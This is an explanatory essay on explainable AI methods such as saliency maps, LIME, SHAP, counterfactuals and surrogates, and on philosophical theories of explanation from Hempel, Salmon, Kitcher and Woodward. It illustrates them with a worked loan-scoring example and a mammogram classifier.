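# Why a model gave this output for these inputs: explainable AI and philosophical accounts of explanation

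## The question and the tools that try to answer it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for making the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour mostly from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote by hand. Lenders, hospitals, courts and employers use such models to inform decisions about people, who sometimes ask why the model gave the output it did. Engineers ask too, often because they suspect a mistake. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, phrases the question as "why am I getting this output for these inputs?" and observes that writers on the subject have mostly approached it by analogy with scientific explanation, often causal explanation.

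Suppose a lender's model scores loan applicants by subtracting twice their debt from their income, both in thousands, and the lender approves anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 30 − 2 × 10 = 10, so the lender refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why. Real credit models have many more inputs and rarely such a simple formula, but a reader can check every explanation of this one by hand.

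The applicant's "why" could mean at least four things. The applicant may be asking which inputs mattered and how much, or what would have changed the output, such as how much more income or how much less debt would have been enough. The question may also be how the model computed the score, though engineers ask this more often. Or the applicant may want to know whether the refusal was justified, for instance whether it is fair to count debt double. A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. For example, "30 minus 20 is 10, and 10 is less than 20" completely describes how the model reached the score, but it doesn't help the applicant judge whether the rule is sensible.

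### Which part explains which

Most of the debate concerns supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict from examples with known answers. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, divides it into parts, which look like this in the loan case:

| Part | Symbol | In the loan case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System in the world | S | People who borrow money and then repay it or default |
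| Data | D | The lender's records of past borrowers: income, debt, and whether each one repaid |
| Optimisation procedure | O | The routine that adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions fit the records |
| Model | M | The program with its parameters, here 1 for income and −2 for debt |
| Trained function | F | The pairing of every possible income and debt with a score |
| Output | ŷ | This applicant's score of 10, and the refusal that follows |

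Developers usually hold back some of the data during training to check that the function also fits cases the optimisation procedure never used. M and F are easy to confuse. A program that subtracts the debt and then subtracts it again computes the same function as the lender's program, but by different steps. Someone who can only submit applications and see the scores has access to F and knows nothing about M.

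Philosophers call the thing to be explained the *explanandum* and the thing that explains it the *explanans*. Räz sorts explanations by the parts to which their explanandum and explanans belong. An explanation that uses the trained model to explain one output has the type M → ŷ. One that uses the model and its training to explain why the trained function does well on new cases has the type {M, O} → F. When a scientist uses a model to learn something about the world, the explanandum lies in D or S, and the model is part of the explanans.

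This scheme helps catch real confusions. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy", and that even data scientists with experience in causal inference confuse the two. The first question is about an output, while the second is about a borrower, whom the model may describe badly. Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, give readers of the philosophical literature much the same warning, and add that some authors use "model" both for a neural network and for a simpler model of that network. Räz uses the scheme against the common argument that information about a model's inner workings is irrelevant to applicants because they do not care about those workings. An applicant may not want M explained, but it does not follow that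 M has no place in a good explanation of ŷ.

### What the tools return

The best-known tools date from the 2010s, and most give local explanations, which cover one output rather than the model's behaviour as a whole. Several are feature attribution methods that give each input feature a score for its share in the output.

The simplest attribution is a derivative. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with a neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. For a given photograph and class, they computed the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives. They ignored the signs, took the largest value across the colour channels, and drew the result as a picture called a saliency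 map. Its bright pixels are the ones where a small change moves the score most. The maps fell on the object often enough to help locate it, although nobody had trained the network on object locations. In a 2013 competition, a method built on them had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner.

For the loan model, the slopes are 1 for income and −2 for debt, so a saliency map would show debt twice as bright as income. The map would look the same for every applicant because the formula is linear. In a deep network, the slopes vary from input to input, and so does the map.

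LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), does something similar without looking inside the model. It first describes the input in terms a person can read, such as which words a text contains. It then makes many altered copies of the input by deleting words at random, runs the model on each copy, and records the outputs. Finally, it fits a simple model to these results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. This is usually a linear model with only a few terms, whose coefficients are the explanation, although the general scheme also allows decision trees and lists of rules.

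With numerical inputs, one can change the values slightly instead of deleting words. An income of 31 with a debt of 10 scores 11; an income of 30 with a debt of 9 scores 12; an income of 28 with a debt of 11 scores 6. A linear fit to such points recovers the weights 1 and −2 exactly, because the loan model is itself linear. But if the fit is to the lender's decision instead of the score, both coefficients are zero, because every near neighbour of this applicant is also refused. Only a sample wide enough to include some approvals gives either feature a nonzero coefficient. The coefficients therefore depend on whether the explanandum is the score or the decision, and on how close to the applicant the sampled points are.

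The method can reveal flaws that an accuracy score doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. The explanation of one prediction rested on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The method works less well when a model's output curves so sharply around an input that no straight line fits it even locally. The user can at least measure how well the line fits the sampled outputs, and trust the explanation less if the fit is poor.

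*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which takes a different approach and divides the gap between this output and a typical one among the inputs. The name stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations, after the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players according to what each contributed. Suppose past applicants had an average income of 50 and an average debt of 8, and that the two vary independently. Someone who knew nothing about the new applicant would expect a score of 50 − 16 = 34, which is the base value. Learning that the income is 30 lowers the expected score to 14, a change of −20. Learning that the debt is 10 lowers it to 10, a change of −4. SHAP therefore assigns −20 to income and −4 to debt, and adding these to the base value gives the applicant's actual score, 34 − 20 − 4 = 10.

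For a linear model with independent features, each feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Here the scores are 1 × (30 − 50) for income and −2 × (10 − 8) for debt. In other models, the change from learning a feature can depend on which features one already knows, so SHAP averages the changes over every possible order. The number of orders grows rapidly with the number of features, so in practice software approximates the average.

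Lundberg and Lee proved that this way of sharing is the only additive one that meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the output; a missing feature must get zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall. This uniqueness holds only once someone has decided what it means for a feature to be missing, and a different base value would give the same applicant different scores.

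The two kinds of attribution rank the applicant's inputs differently. Debt matters twice as much as income by slope, but income matters five times as much as debt by SHAP. Both results are correct, because the slope measures what one more unit of an input would do, while the SHAP score depends on how far this applicant is from the average one. The question "Which input mattered most?" therefore has no answer until the person asking chooses one of these measures or some other.

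### Changed inputs, rules and imitations

A counterfactual explanation names a changed input for which the model would have given a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people like the loan applicant. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change next time. They argued that explanations can do this without conveying the model's internal logic. A similar, earlier method by Martens and Provost found words whose removal would change a document's classification.

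The loan applicant has many counterfactuals. An income of 40 with the same debt would reach a score of 20, as would a debt of 5 with the same income, or an income of 34 with a debt of 7. Wachter and colleagues look for the nearest one. Writing x for the actual input, x′ for the changed input and y′ for the desired output, they minimise

λ · (F(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where the first term penalises missing the desired output and d measures how far the input has moved. They raise λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. Starting the search from different random points can turn up several distinct counterfactuals, and they recommend offering more than one, since the nearest may involve something the person cannot change.

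The answer depends heavily on d. If d adds up squared changes, the nearest successful application changes both features a little, to an income of 32 and a debt of 6. Wachter and colleagues prefer to divide each change by the feature's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation) and add up the results, which tends to change few features. If incomes have a spread of 10 and debts a spread of 4, raising the income by 10 adds 1 to d and cutting the debt by 5 adds 1.25, so the applicant hears about income. If debts have a spread of 6, the same cut in debt adds only about 0.83, so the applicant hears about debt instead.

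An experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows that a poorly chosen distance measure can produce impossible counterfactuals. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, using data known to produce models biased against Black students. Then they searched for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search returned a race of 0.3, although the data code race as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Adjusting for the spread of each feature brought the grades back into a plausible range. The counterfactuals for Black students also changed their race to white, which is direct evidence that the network's treatment of those students depended on race. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual that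 leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to get a different output.

Images are harder still, because the same kind of search finds barely visible changes to a photograph that flip the network's label. These changes are formally counterfactuals, but they hardly help anyone understand the classification.

Rules are the oldest kind of explanation in the field. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, used hand-written rules, one of which inferred from an organism's stain and shape that it was probably *Neisseria*. The physician could ask for the reasoning and see the rules behind the advice. Models that learn from data usually contain no such rules. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes two responses. One is formal methods, which use logic to find a smallest set of feature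 values that guarantees the output. For the loan applicant, that set contains both features, because an income of 30 would be approved with no debt, and a debt of 10 would be approved with an income of 100. An applicant with an income of 15 would be refused whatever the debt, so the set would contain only income.

The more common response is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the complex one. LIME builds a surrogate near one input. A global surrogate imitates the model everywhere, and in the 1990s Craven and Shavlik were already extracting decision trees from trained neural networks. A crude surrogate for the loan model might be "approve if income is at least 40". It matches the model's verdict on our applicant. But it ignores debt, and it refuses someone with an income of 30 and no debt, whom the real model approves with a score of 30. So a surrogate can match an output while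 leaving out a variable that helped produce it. Even local surrogates have this problem to some degree. Wachter and colleagues found that they can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance in a model with only one variable.

Researchers still discuss these families in 2026. Martens and colleagues name feature importance, saliency maps and counterfactual explanations as the popular approaches, and their examples include SHAP and LIME. Buijsman lists the same families and adds newer tools that borrow from causal inference. These include work by Geiger, Potts and Icard, who describe a network using equations for how its variables depend on one another.

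### Why computer scientists turned to philosophers

By this point the applicant could have five or six explanations of one refusal, each correct by the standard of the method that produced it. Martens and colleagues complain that much research is done without asking which explanation is good. Researchers define importance in some way, such as the steepest gradient, the largest Shapley value or the largest coefficient in a surrogate, and then write an algorithm to compute it. The results can be odd. Martens and colleagues give the example of a rejected applicant who receives a list of the 100 most important features, when an extra $200 of income would have secured the loan. Mattioli and colleagues likewise find that the field has no agreed definition of "explanation".

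Philosophers had been arguing for decades over how to define explanation. The modern debate goes back to *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, in which Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) set out to say what it takes to answer "why?" and not only "what?". They called the statement of the fact to be explained the explanandum and the statements that explain it the explanans. They held, roughly, that one explains a fact by deducing it from true statements that include a general law. One of their cases is a thermometer plunged into hot water, whose mercury first drops and then rises. The glass warms and expands before the mercury does, and the mercury then expands more than the glass. Both the drop and the rise follow from the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about the thermometer.

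No theory of scientific explanation has won general agreement, as Räz says, but XAI can still draw on the long debate and its test cases. Knoks and Raleigh note that philosophers have long worked on questions XAI now faces, such as when one explanation is better than another and when a simplification becomes an oversimplification. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, these theories are about explanations of why things happen and were never meant to cover "explaining" a decision in the sense of justifying it. If so, the analogy with science can help with the applicant's questions about inputs, changes and computation, but it was not designed for the question about fairness.

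The most useful of the borrowed test cases is a flagpole. Given the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, anyone can derive the length of the shadow. With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow on level ground, and the derivation seems to explain why the shadow is that long. One can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, but hardly anyone would accept that the pole is ten metres high *because* its shadow is ten metres long. Both derivations are valid and use the same laws, so explaining a fact must require more than deriving it.

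The lender's formula also allows derivation in both directions. We can derive the score from the income and the debt (30 − 20 = 10), or the income from the score and the debt (10 + 20 = 30). But the score of 10 does not explain why the applicant earns 30. In the flagpole case, an obvious diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. It is much less obvious whether an income causes a score in that sense or is only arithmetically related to it.

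## The view that every output already has a scientific explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that several established accounts of scientific explanation apply to neural networks just as they apply to any natural phenomenon. One of these accounts requires little more than a valid derivation from true premises, so the applicant's refusal may need no explanation beyond its derivation. If this is right, every output of every network already has an explanation, and XAI tools serve some other purpose.

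Erasmus and colleagues accept that accurate networks are often complex but deny that complexity makes anything less explainable. They therefore reject the common belief that a model's accuracy trades off against its explainability. That belief assumes that hard problems call for complex networks and that complex networks are harder to explain. It implies that if doctors can trust only what someone can explain, they can trust a diagnostic system less as it becomes more accurate. Erasmus and colleagues find this conclusion odd, since accuracy ought to count in a system's favour.

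### Laws, probabilities and causal processes

Philosophers now call Hempel and Oppenheim's account of 1948 the deductive-nomological account, where "nomological" means roughly "involving laws". An explanation is an argument of this form:

> L₁, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
>
> C₁, …, Cₖ (particular conditions)
>
> Therefore E (the explanandum)

The account requires true premises, a valid deduction, and laws that are essential to the argument. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a steel bearing that starts to move on a flat table. The law is that magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals, and the condition is that someone has brought a magnet close.

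Many events don't follow from any exceptionless law. For these, Hempel added the inductive-statistical account in 1965:

> S₁, …, Sᵣ (statistical laws)
>
> C₁, …, Cₖ (particular conditions)
>
> Therefore, with probability r, E

Suppose most people with a streptococcus infection recover quickly if they take penicillin. Jones had the infection, took penicillin and recovered quickly. The premises make his recovery probable but don't guarantee it. Hempel required this probability, r, to be high, so if fewer than half of such patients recovered quickly, he would not have accepted the penicillin as an explanation of Jones's recovery.

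In both of Hempel's accounts, to explain an event is to show that anyone who knew the laws and the conditions should have expected it. The philosopher Wesley Salmon came to think that an explanation should trace the event's physical history instead. His causal-mechanical account of 1984 has a different form:

> P (causal processes) and I (causal interactions)
>
> Together they bring about E

A causal process is one that can carry a mark. For example, a scuffed baseball keeps its scuff as it flies. A moving shadow is not a causal process, because a distortion in it vanishes once the object causing it is out of the way. A causal interaction happens when two processes meet and change each other, as when two cars collide and both come away with dents. This account handles the flagpole easily, because light travels past the pole to the ground, but nothing travels from the shadow to make the pole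 ten metres high.

Erasmus and colleagues add the newer mechanist account, on which one explains a phenomenon by describing the parts and activities that produce it.

### Whether complexity can undo an explanation

Erasmus and colleagues' central claim, which they call the indefeasibility thesis, is that making an explanation of a phenomenon more complex does not make the phenomenon less explainable. They argue for it one account of explanation at a time. In a deductive explanation, one can replace a law L with a set of more detailed laws that together entail L, and E still follows. Someone explaining the steel bearing could add friction, the magnet's starting distance and the laws of motion, and the argument would be longer but still valid. In a causal-mechanical explanation, one can describe the processes and interactions in finer detail, and they remain processes and interactions.

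The thesis is harder to defend on the inductive-statistical account. Suppose Jones turns out to have had a penicillin-resistant strain, from which only one patient in ten recovers quickly. Adding this fact to the explanans makes the recovery improbable. Erasmus and colleagues anticipate such cases and reply that the explanation becomes less successful, but the event remains just as explainable by the same kind of inference. However, Hempel required a high probability, and when they set out his account they accept that a low one leaves the event unexplained, so an added fact can destroy an inductive-statistical explanation. Deductive explanations avoid this problem because adding a true premise cannot make a valid argument invalid. The thesis is therefore safest for deductive explanations. This helps its defenders, because most trained networks do the same arithmetic every time they receive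 the same input.

Erasmus and colleagues accept that their thesis counts many bad explanations as explanations. They cite a philosophers' example in which a witch hexes some salt with a wand and the salt then dissolves in water. They say that adding the hex to an otherwise good explanation makes it much worse, but that the result is still an explanation.

### A mammogram and a loan

Their main example is a system that assesses breast density in mammograms. Dense breast tissue is a risk factor for cancer, and radiologists rate density on a standard four-category scale: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense. The system is a ResNet-18, an image-classifying network with 18 layers. The first 17 are convolutional, which means they pass small filters over the image, and the last combines the results into a score for each category. Lehman and colleagues describe the system in *Mammographic breast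 density assessment using deep learning*. They drew on 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women, training the system on 41,479 and testing it on 8,677 others.

In testing, the system agreed with the experts on 77% of images when choosing among the four categories, and on 87% when only separating dense from non-dense tissue. In a clinic, the figures rose to 90% and 94%, but the radiologists there were reviewing the system's own assessments, which may have made them more likely to agree.

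Suppose the network classifies one image as dense. For a deductive explanation, Erasmus and colleagues would list every weight in the network, the connections between nodes, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the system chooses the most probable category. The classification follows from these by calculation. For a causal-mechanical explanation, they would describe how the image passes through the network layer by layer. They count the operations of each layer as causal processes and the signals between nodes as causal interactions.

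The statistical account uses facts about the training procedure and the training images to explain why the system's classifications are probably accurate. That is worth knowing, but it explains the system's success rate rather than a particular classification. If a woman asks why the network put her image in the dense category, the fact that it usually agrees with radiologists doesn't answer her question.

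The deductive account is easier to inspect with the loan model:

> L₁: Every applicant's score is their income minus twice their debt.
>
> L₂: The lender refuses every applicant who scores below 20.
>
> C₁: This applicant has an income of 30.
>
> C₂: This applicant has a debt of 10.
>
> Therefore E: The lender refuses this applicant.

The premises are true, the conclusion follows, and the argument fails without L₁ or L₂. If L₁ and L₂ count as laws, this is a complete deductive-nomological explanation of the refusal. An argument about the mammogram network would have the same form, with millions of weights in place of the 1 and the −2. No person could follow it line by line, but a computer carries out the calculation every time it runs the network.

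Under this account, too many arguments count as explanations. Suppose the applicant signed the form in blue ink. The lender does refuse everyone who has an income of 30 and a debt of 10 and signs in blue ink, and the refusal follows from that generalisation as validly as from the real rule. Salmon made the same point with a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Erasmus and colleagues can reply, as they do about the salt, that an explanation with an irrelevant premise is a poor one but still an explanation. However, the applicant wanted to know, among other things, which inputs mattered, and the deductive account does not rule out the ink.

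The full list of weights in the mammogram network has a similar defect. It will include weights that were multiplied by zero for this image and contributed nothing to the result, alongside the weights that decided it. A patient reader could find out which pixels made a difference, but only by working out what the network would have done with other images, which the deduction doesn't cover.

### Explaining, understanding and interpreting

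Erasmus and colleagues argue that people keep asking for explanations, even though explanations are already available, because they want to understand the ones that exist. In their view, understanding a phenomenon requires having an explanation of it, but someone can have an explanation without understanding the phenomenon. Understanding also depends on the person, so an engineer may follow an account of a network that a radiologist or a patient cannot. Complexity can therefore prevent people from understanding an explanation without making it any less of an explanation.

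They use "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that someone finds easier to understand. One kind of interpretation narrows the explanandum. Their example is a network that has learned to output the absolute value of any number. Someone who needs to explain its outputs only for positive inputs can replace "the output is |x|" with "the output is x". In the loan case, the lender could look only at applicants who have a debt of 10. The rule then reduces to "refuse anyone with an income below 40". This is still correct for those applicants, and most people would find it easier to apply than the formula.

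Other interpretations are approximations, such as surrogate decision trees, where the trade-off returns. A small tree is easy to read but often disagrees with the network, and making it more faithful usually makes it very large. Erasmus and colleagues classify LIME and SHAP as methods that both narrow and approximate.

In practice, a hospital still faces much the same choice between a system it can follow and one that may be more accurate, so Erasmus and colleagues have mostly renamed the trade-off. Their distinction between explanation and interpretation is still useful, because it separates two complaints that need different remedies. A lender that keeps its formula secret has withheld an explanation, whereas one that publishes ten million weights has given an explanation, at least on the deductive account, but its applicants still need an interpretation.

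### Kitcher's account and Prasetya's reply

The indefeasibility thesis rests on a survey of accounts of explanation, so its strength depends on which accounts were chosen. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, agrees with Erasmus and colleagues about the accounts they chose but points out that they omitted the unificationist account, which Philip Kitcher developed in the 1980s. Kitcher thought that science explains by repeatedly using a few patterns of reasoning to derive many different facts. Newton's laws, for instance, cover planets, tides and projectiles.

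Kitcher made this idea precise with argument patterns. One starts with a sentence such as "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle cell anemia" and replaces some of its terms with letters: "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". Filling instructions specify what may replace each letter, here the name of an allele for A and a trait for P. An argument pattern consists of a series of such sentences, their filling instructions, and a statement of which sentences are premises and what follows from what. A set of patterns unifies our beliefs better if it contains fewer patterns, yields more conclusions, and is more stringent, meaning that its filling instructions leave less freedom. Without the stringency condition, one could "unify" all knowledge under the pattern "P; if P then Q; therefore Q".

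The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kitcher's own solution to the flagpole problem. We already explain the sizes of objects by how they came into being and what has happened to them since. If we also derived sizes from shadows, we would add a pattern but reach no new conclusions. If we used shadows *instead* of origins, we would lose many conclusions, since plenty of objects have no shadow. The best set of patterns therefore excludes the shadow derivation, which is why, for Kitcher, that derivation doesn't explain an object's size.

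Prasetya applies these tests to the mammogram network. The network meets the stringency test, because only numbers that encode pixels can fill the places in its first layer. But it classifies only breast tissue, so its derivations reach few kinds of conclusion. They also need an enormous number of premises, because each weight is a premise. Prasetya concludes that the network cannot provide unifying explanations. On Kitcher's account, then, complexity can make something less explainable, and the indefeasibility thesis is false.

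Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation from a less unifying set of patterns is still an explanation, even if it advances understanding less than one from the most unifying set. They add that unification is a property of theories rather than of single explanations, and that research on AI does unify. For example, gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step, is part of the analysis of many networks, and researchers can approximate many different networks with decision trees.

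Neither reply matches what Kitcher meant. His test of whether a derivation is an acceptable explanation was whether it belongs to the *best* unifying set. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (Valentino and Freitas, 2022), a survey of these accounts for AI researchers, likewise reports that for Kitcher only the best explanation available at a given time is valid. If belonging to a less unifying set were enough, the shadow would again explain the flagpole's height, because the shadow derivation belongs to such a set too. Gradient descent helps explain how the weights of many networks were set, but the patient with the mammogram asked for an explanation of an output, not of the weights.

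Prasetya's argument also has a weak point, because it treats each weight as a separate premise in the pattern. A single schematic sentence could instead say "the value of a node is this function of the weighted sum of its inputs", and the weights would fill in its letters, much as the masses and positions of planets fill in the letters of Newton's laws. The same pattern would then cover every node in many networks. It would still need millions of numbers, but so would a Newtonian derivation about millions of asteroids, and we don't count that against Newton's laws. Kitcher gave no exact rule for weighing these considerations against one another, so his account may not settle the matter.

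In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn thinks both sides are wrong to treat all networks alike. Freeborn's main case is a small network that learns addition on a clock face, where 10 + 5 = 3. The network saw some of the possible pairs of numbers in training and soon answered all of those correctly, but it did no better than chance on the rest, so it had in effect memorised a list. After much longer training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs suddenly became nearly perfect. When researchers examined its calculations, they found one procedure, based on rotations, that handled every pair.

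Researchers can use that single procedure to explain the later network's answers, but the earlier network has only a patchwork. Freeborn argues that a patchwork is the normal result, because training does little to reorganise a network once its predictions are good enough. In the clock case, the training also penalised large weights, which favoured simpler solutions, and the task had a simple rule to find, which reading mammograms may not have. If Freeborn is right, researchers must study each network to find out whether its outputs have a unifying explanation.

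### Whether weights are laws, and whether anyone can check them

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez objects more broadly that it is either trivial or false to claim that opaque models are scientifically explainable. The claim is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, since something always did. If an explanation is instead a text that truly describes what produced the output, Páez argues that the claim is false, because no one can be sure of having such a text for a deep network. Erasmus and colleagues explicitly reject the trivial reading and say they are concerned with explanations that people give, so the dispute is about explanations as texts.

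Páez argues that the deductive explanation of the mammogram contains no laws. Hempel held that a law must be general in form and cannot be equivalent to a finite list of statements about particular things. A description of a trained network looks like such a list, stating that one weight is 0.3, another is −1.2, and so on.

Páez is right that weights are not laws, but they can serve as conditions in a deductive explanation. An astronomer who derives the future position of Mars from Newton's laws also needs the masses of Mars and the sun, which are particular facts and belong among the conditions C₁ to Cₖ. The weights can go there too. The explanation then still needs a law, and the obvious candidate is that a working computer returns the value its program specifies for the input. That statement is general enough, but it seems more like a definition of "working" than a discovery about nature,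 and the rest of the derivation is arithmetic.

The trained function might serve as the law instead. "The score is income minus twice the debt" covers applicants the lender has never met, so it is not shorthand for a finite list of cases. It also implies that this applicant would have scored 11 with an income of 31. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, Hempel regarded such support for counterfactuals as a sign that a generalisation is a law. Accidental truths lack this support. If every member of a school board happens to be bald, it does not follow that a new member would be.

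On the other hand, the loan formula describes one lender's model and will stop being true when the lender retrains that model. The deductive-nomological account has always had trouble with generalisations of limited scope. Mendel's law of segregation, for example, has exceptions, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a law or a generalisation that explains without being one. If a generalisation can explain without being a law, the loan formula can explain the refusal, but the deductive-nomological account needs amending. Páez's objection therefore counts against Hempel's exact definition more than against the idea that the refusal has an explanation.

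Páez also argues that nobody can verify the weights. Many different settings of a deep network's parameters fit the same data about equally well, so nobody can tell from the data which setting produced an output. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable. Suppose the loan model instead multiplied the debt by one weight and the result by another before adding the income. The weights 1 and −2 would give the same scores as 2 and −1, so no number of repayment records could distinguish the two pairs.

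But anyone who has the model file, including the lender, can read the weights 2 and −1 directly instead of inferring them from the records. They can also recalculate every intermediate value in the hidden layers for this applicant. Non-identifiability doesn't prevent this, because it concerns which weights training selects, or what an outsider can infer about them from the model's behaviour. The objection does apply to the applicant, who sees only a score and has to rely on the lender to report the weights. Even so, both pairs of weights compute the same function, so an explanation that uses only the function would be true whichever pair is in the file.

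Páez also objects that in a non-linear network the effect of one input depends on the others, so even someone who could see all the weights would struggle to connect them with the inputs. This is a good reason to doubt that people can understand the derivation, but the deductive account requires only that the output follow from the weights and the input, which the objection doesn't challenge.

The causal-mechanical explanation has more serious problems. Páez argues that "signals" between nodes are only an analogy, because the nodes exchange numbers and a number cannot carry a physical mark. The chip does contain real causal processes, but tracing them would be a strange way to explain why an image counts as dense. Salmon's account already had this difficulty with gases. Woodward points out in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation* that physicists explain how a gas behaves by making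 general assumptions about how fast its molecules move and how they collide, and then deriving the behaviour of the whole, rather than by following each molecule.

Even a complete trace of the molecules would leave out the important fact that a vast number of other molecular paths would have led to the same pressure. A complete trace of the chip would likewise leave out the fact that many other sequences of electrical events would have produced the same classification. It would also include much that had no bearing on the result, such as the chip's heat. A billiard ball carries a chalk mark through a collision just as it carries its momentum, and Salmon's account gives no way to say that only the momentum explains where the ball goes next.

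### When the output is a random draw

Páez observes that one cannot base a statistical explanation of a prediction on a network's parameters, because a trained network does not behave randomly. That is true of the mammogram classifier, but language models usually produce text by a random draw. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities.

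Suppose the text so far is "The old bridge crosses the", and the model gives "river" a probability of 0.5 and "canal" a probability of 0.2. The software draws "canal". Hempel's statistical account cannot explain this, because some other word had a probability of 0.8 of appearing, so nobody should have expected "canal".

Salmon disagreed with Hempel about such cases. In his statistical-relevance account of 1971, an explanation is a collection of information about what changes an event's probability, not an argument. To explain "canal", one would first give the word's overall probability across all the texts the model might be continuing, which is tiny. One would then sort those texts into groups by every factor that affects the probability of "canal", until no further factor makes a difference within a group. Finally, one would say which group this text belongs to and that the probability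 of "canal" in that group is 0.2. For Salmon, this explains the word as fully as if the probability were 0.9. Woodward notes that Salmon kept this view in his later causal-mechanical work, where he held that one can explain why a particular carbon-14 atom decayed in a short interval even though the chance was low.

The same information would have explained "river" equally well if the software had drawn that instead. Salmon accepted this, but it means that his explanation does not show why the model wrote "canal" *rather than* "river". One way out, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises for quantum mechanics, is to say that such theories explain only the probabilities, not individual outcomes. The deductive account would then be enough, because the probability of 0.2 follows from the weights and the text so far. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Salmon thought it untenable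 to accept only deductive explanations when physics strongly suggests that the universe is not deterministic.

A language model's randomness usually differs from a carbon atom's because the software computes its "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The seed, the weights and the text so far then determine that the model writes "canal". Unless the randomness comes from a physical source, an explanation that gives only the probability of 0.2 is therefore incomplete by Salmon's standard, because it omits the seed, which is a relevant factor. An engineer who has recorded the seed can explain "canal" deductively and, on the same hardware and software, make the model write it again. However, few people who ask why the model wrote "canal" would be satisfied to learn the seed.

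## The view that an explanation shows what would have changed the output

The deductive account could not exclude blue ink from the explanation of why the lender refused the applicant. We can exclude it if the lender would still refuse the same application in a different ink. The philosopher James Woodward built an account of explanation around tests of this kind in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. On this interventionist account, which some writers call manipulationist, we explain an outcome by showing how it would have changed if something else had been different.

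### Interventions

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, discuss a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser roughly like this:

> height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + U

Here U stands for unknown sources of error. Hitchcock and Woodward count the formula as explanatory if it correctly predicts how much taller the plant would have grown with a little more water. The formula is still far from a law of nature, since it may fail for another plant, and it fails for this one if someone pours on a whole season's water on the last day. The loan formula can explain in the same way, even though it will stop being true when the lender retrains the model.

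To test such a formula, someone has to change the amount of water without changing anything else that matters. Woodward's definition of an intervention makes this precise. Let X be the amount of water, Y the height, and I whatever changes X.

1. I causes X. Turning on a tap changes how much water the plant gets.
2. I works as a switch, so that while it is on, nothing else affects X. A greenhouse roof keeps out the rain.
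3. I affects Y only through X. A high-pressure hose breaks this condition if the jet damages the plant.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route other than X. A gardener breaks this condition by giving more water to the plants that stand in the sun.

On Woodward's account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Nobody has to carry the intervention out, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, it need not involve human action, so a burst pipe could count. The conditions for being an intervention mention causes, so Woodward does not define causation in terms of anything more basic.

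To explain why Y has the value y, one then needs a generalisation G, which relates changes in X to changes in Y, and a statement that X has the value x. Together they explain the outcome if they meet three requirements:

- Both they and the statement that Y has the value y are true, or approximately true.
- According to G, setting X to x gives y.
- Some intervention would set X to a different value and thereby change Y, and G correctly gives the new value of Y.

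On this view, a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but not the reverse. Making the pole taller would lengthen the shadow, but lengthening the shadow by other means, such as tilting the ground, would not make the pole taller.

Computer scientists often express the same idea in structural equations, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used to define causes and explanations. For the loan, the equations are:

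> Score := Income − 2 × Debt
>
> Decision := "approve" if Score ≥ 20, otherwise "refuse"

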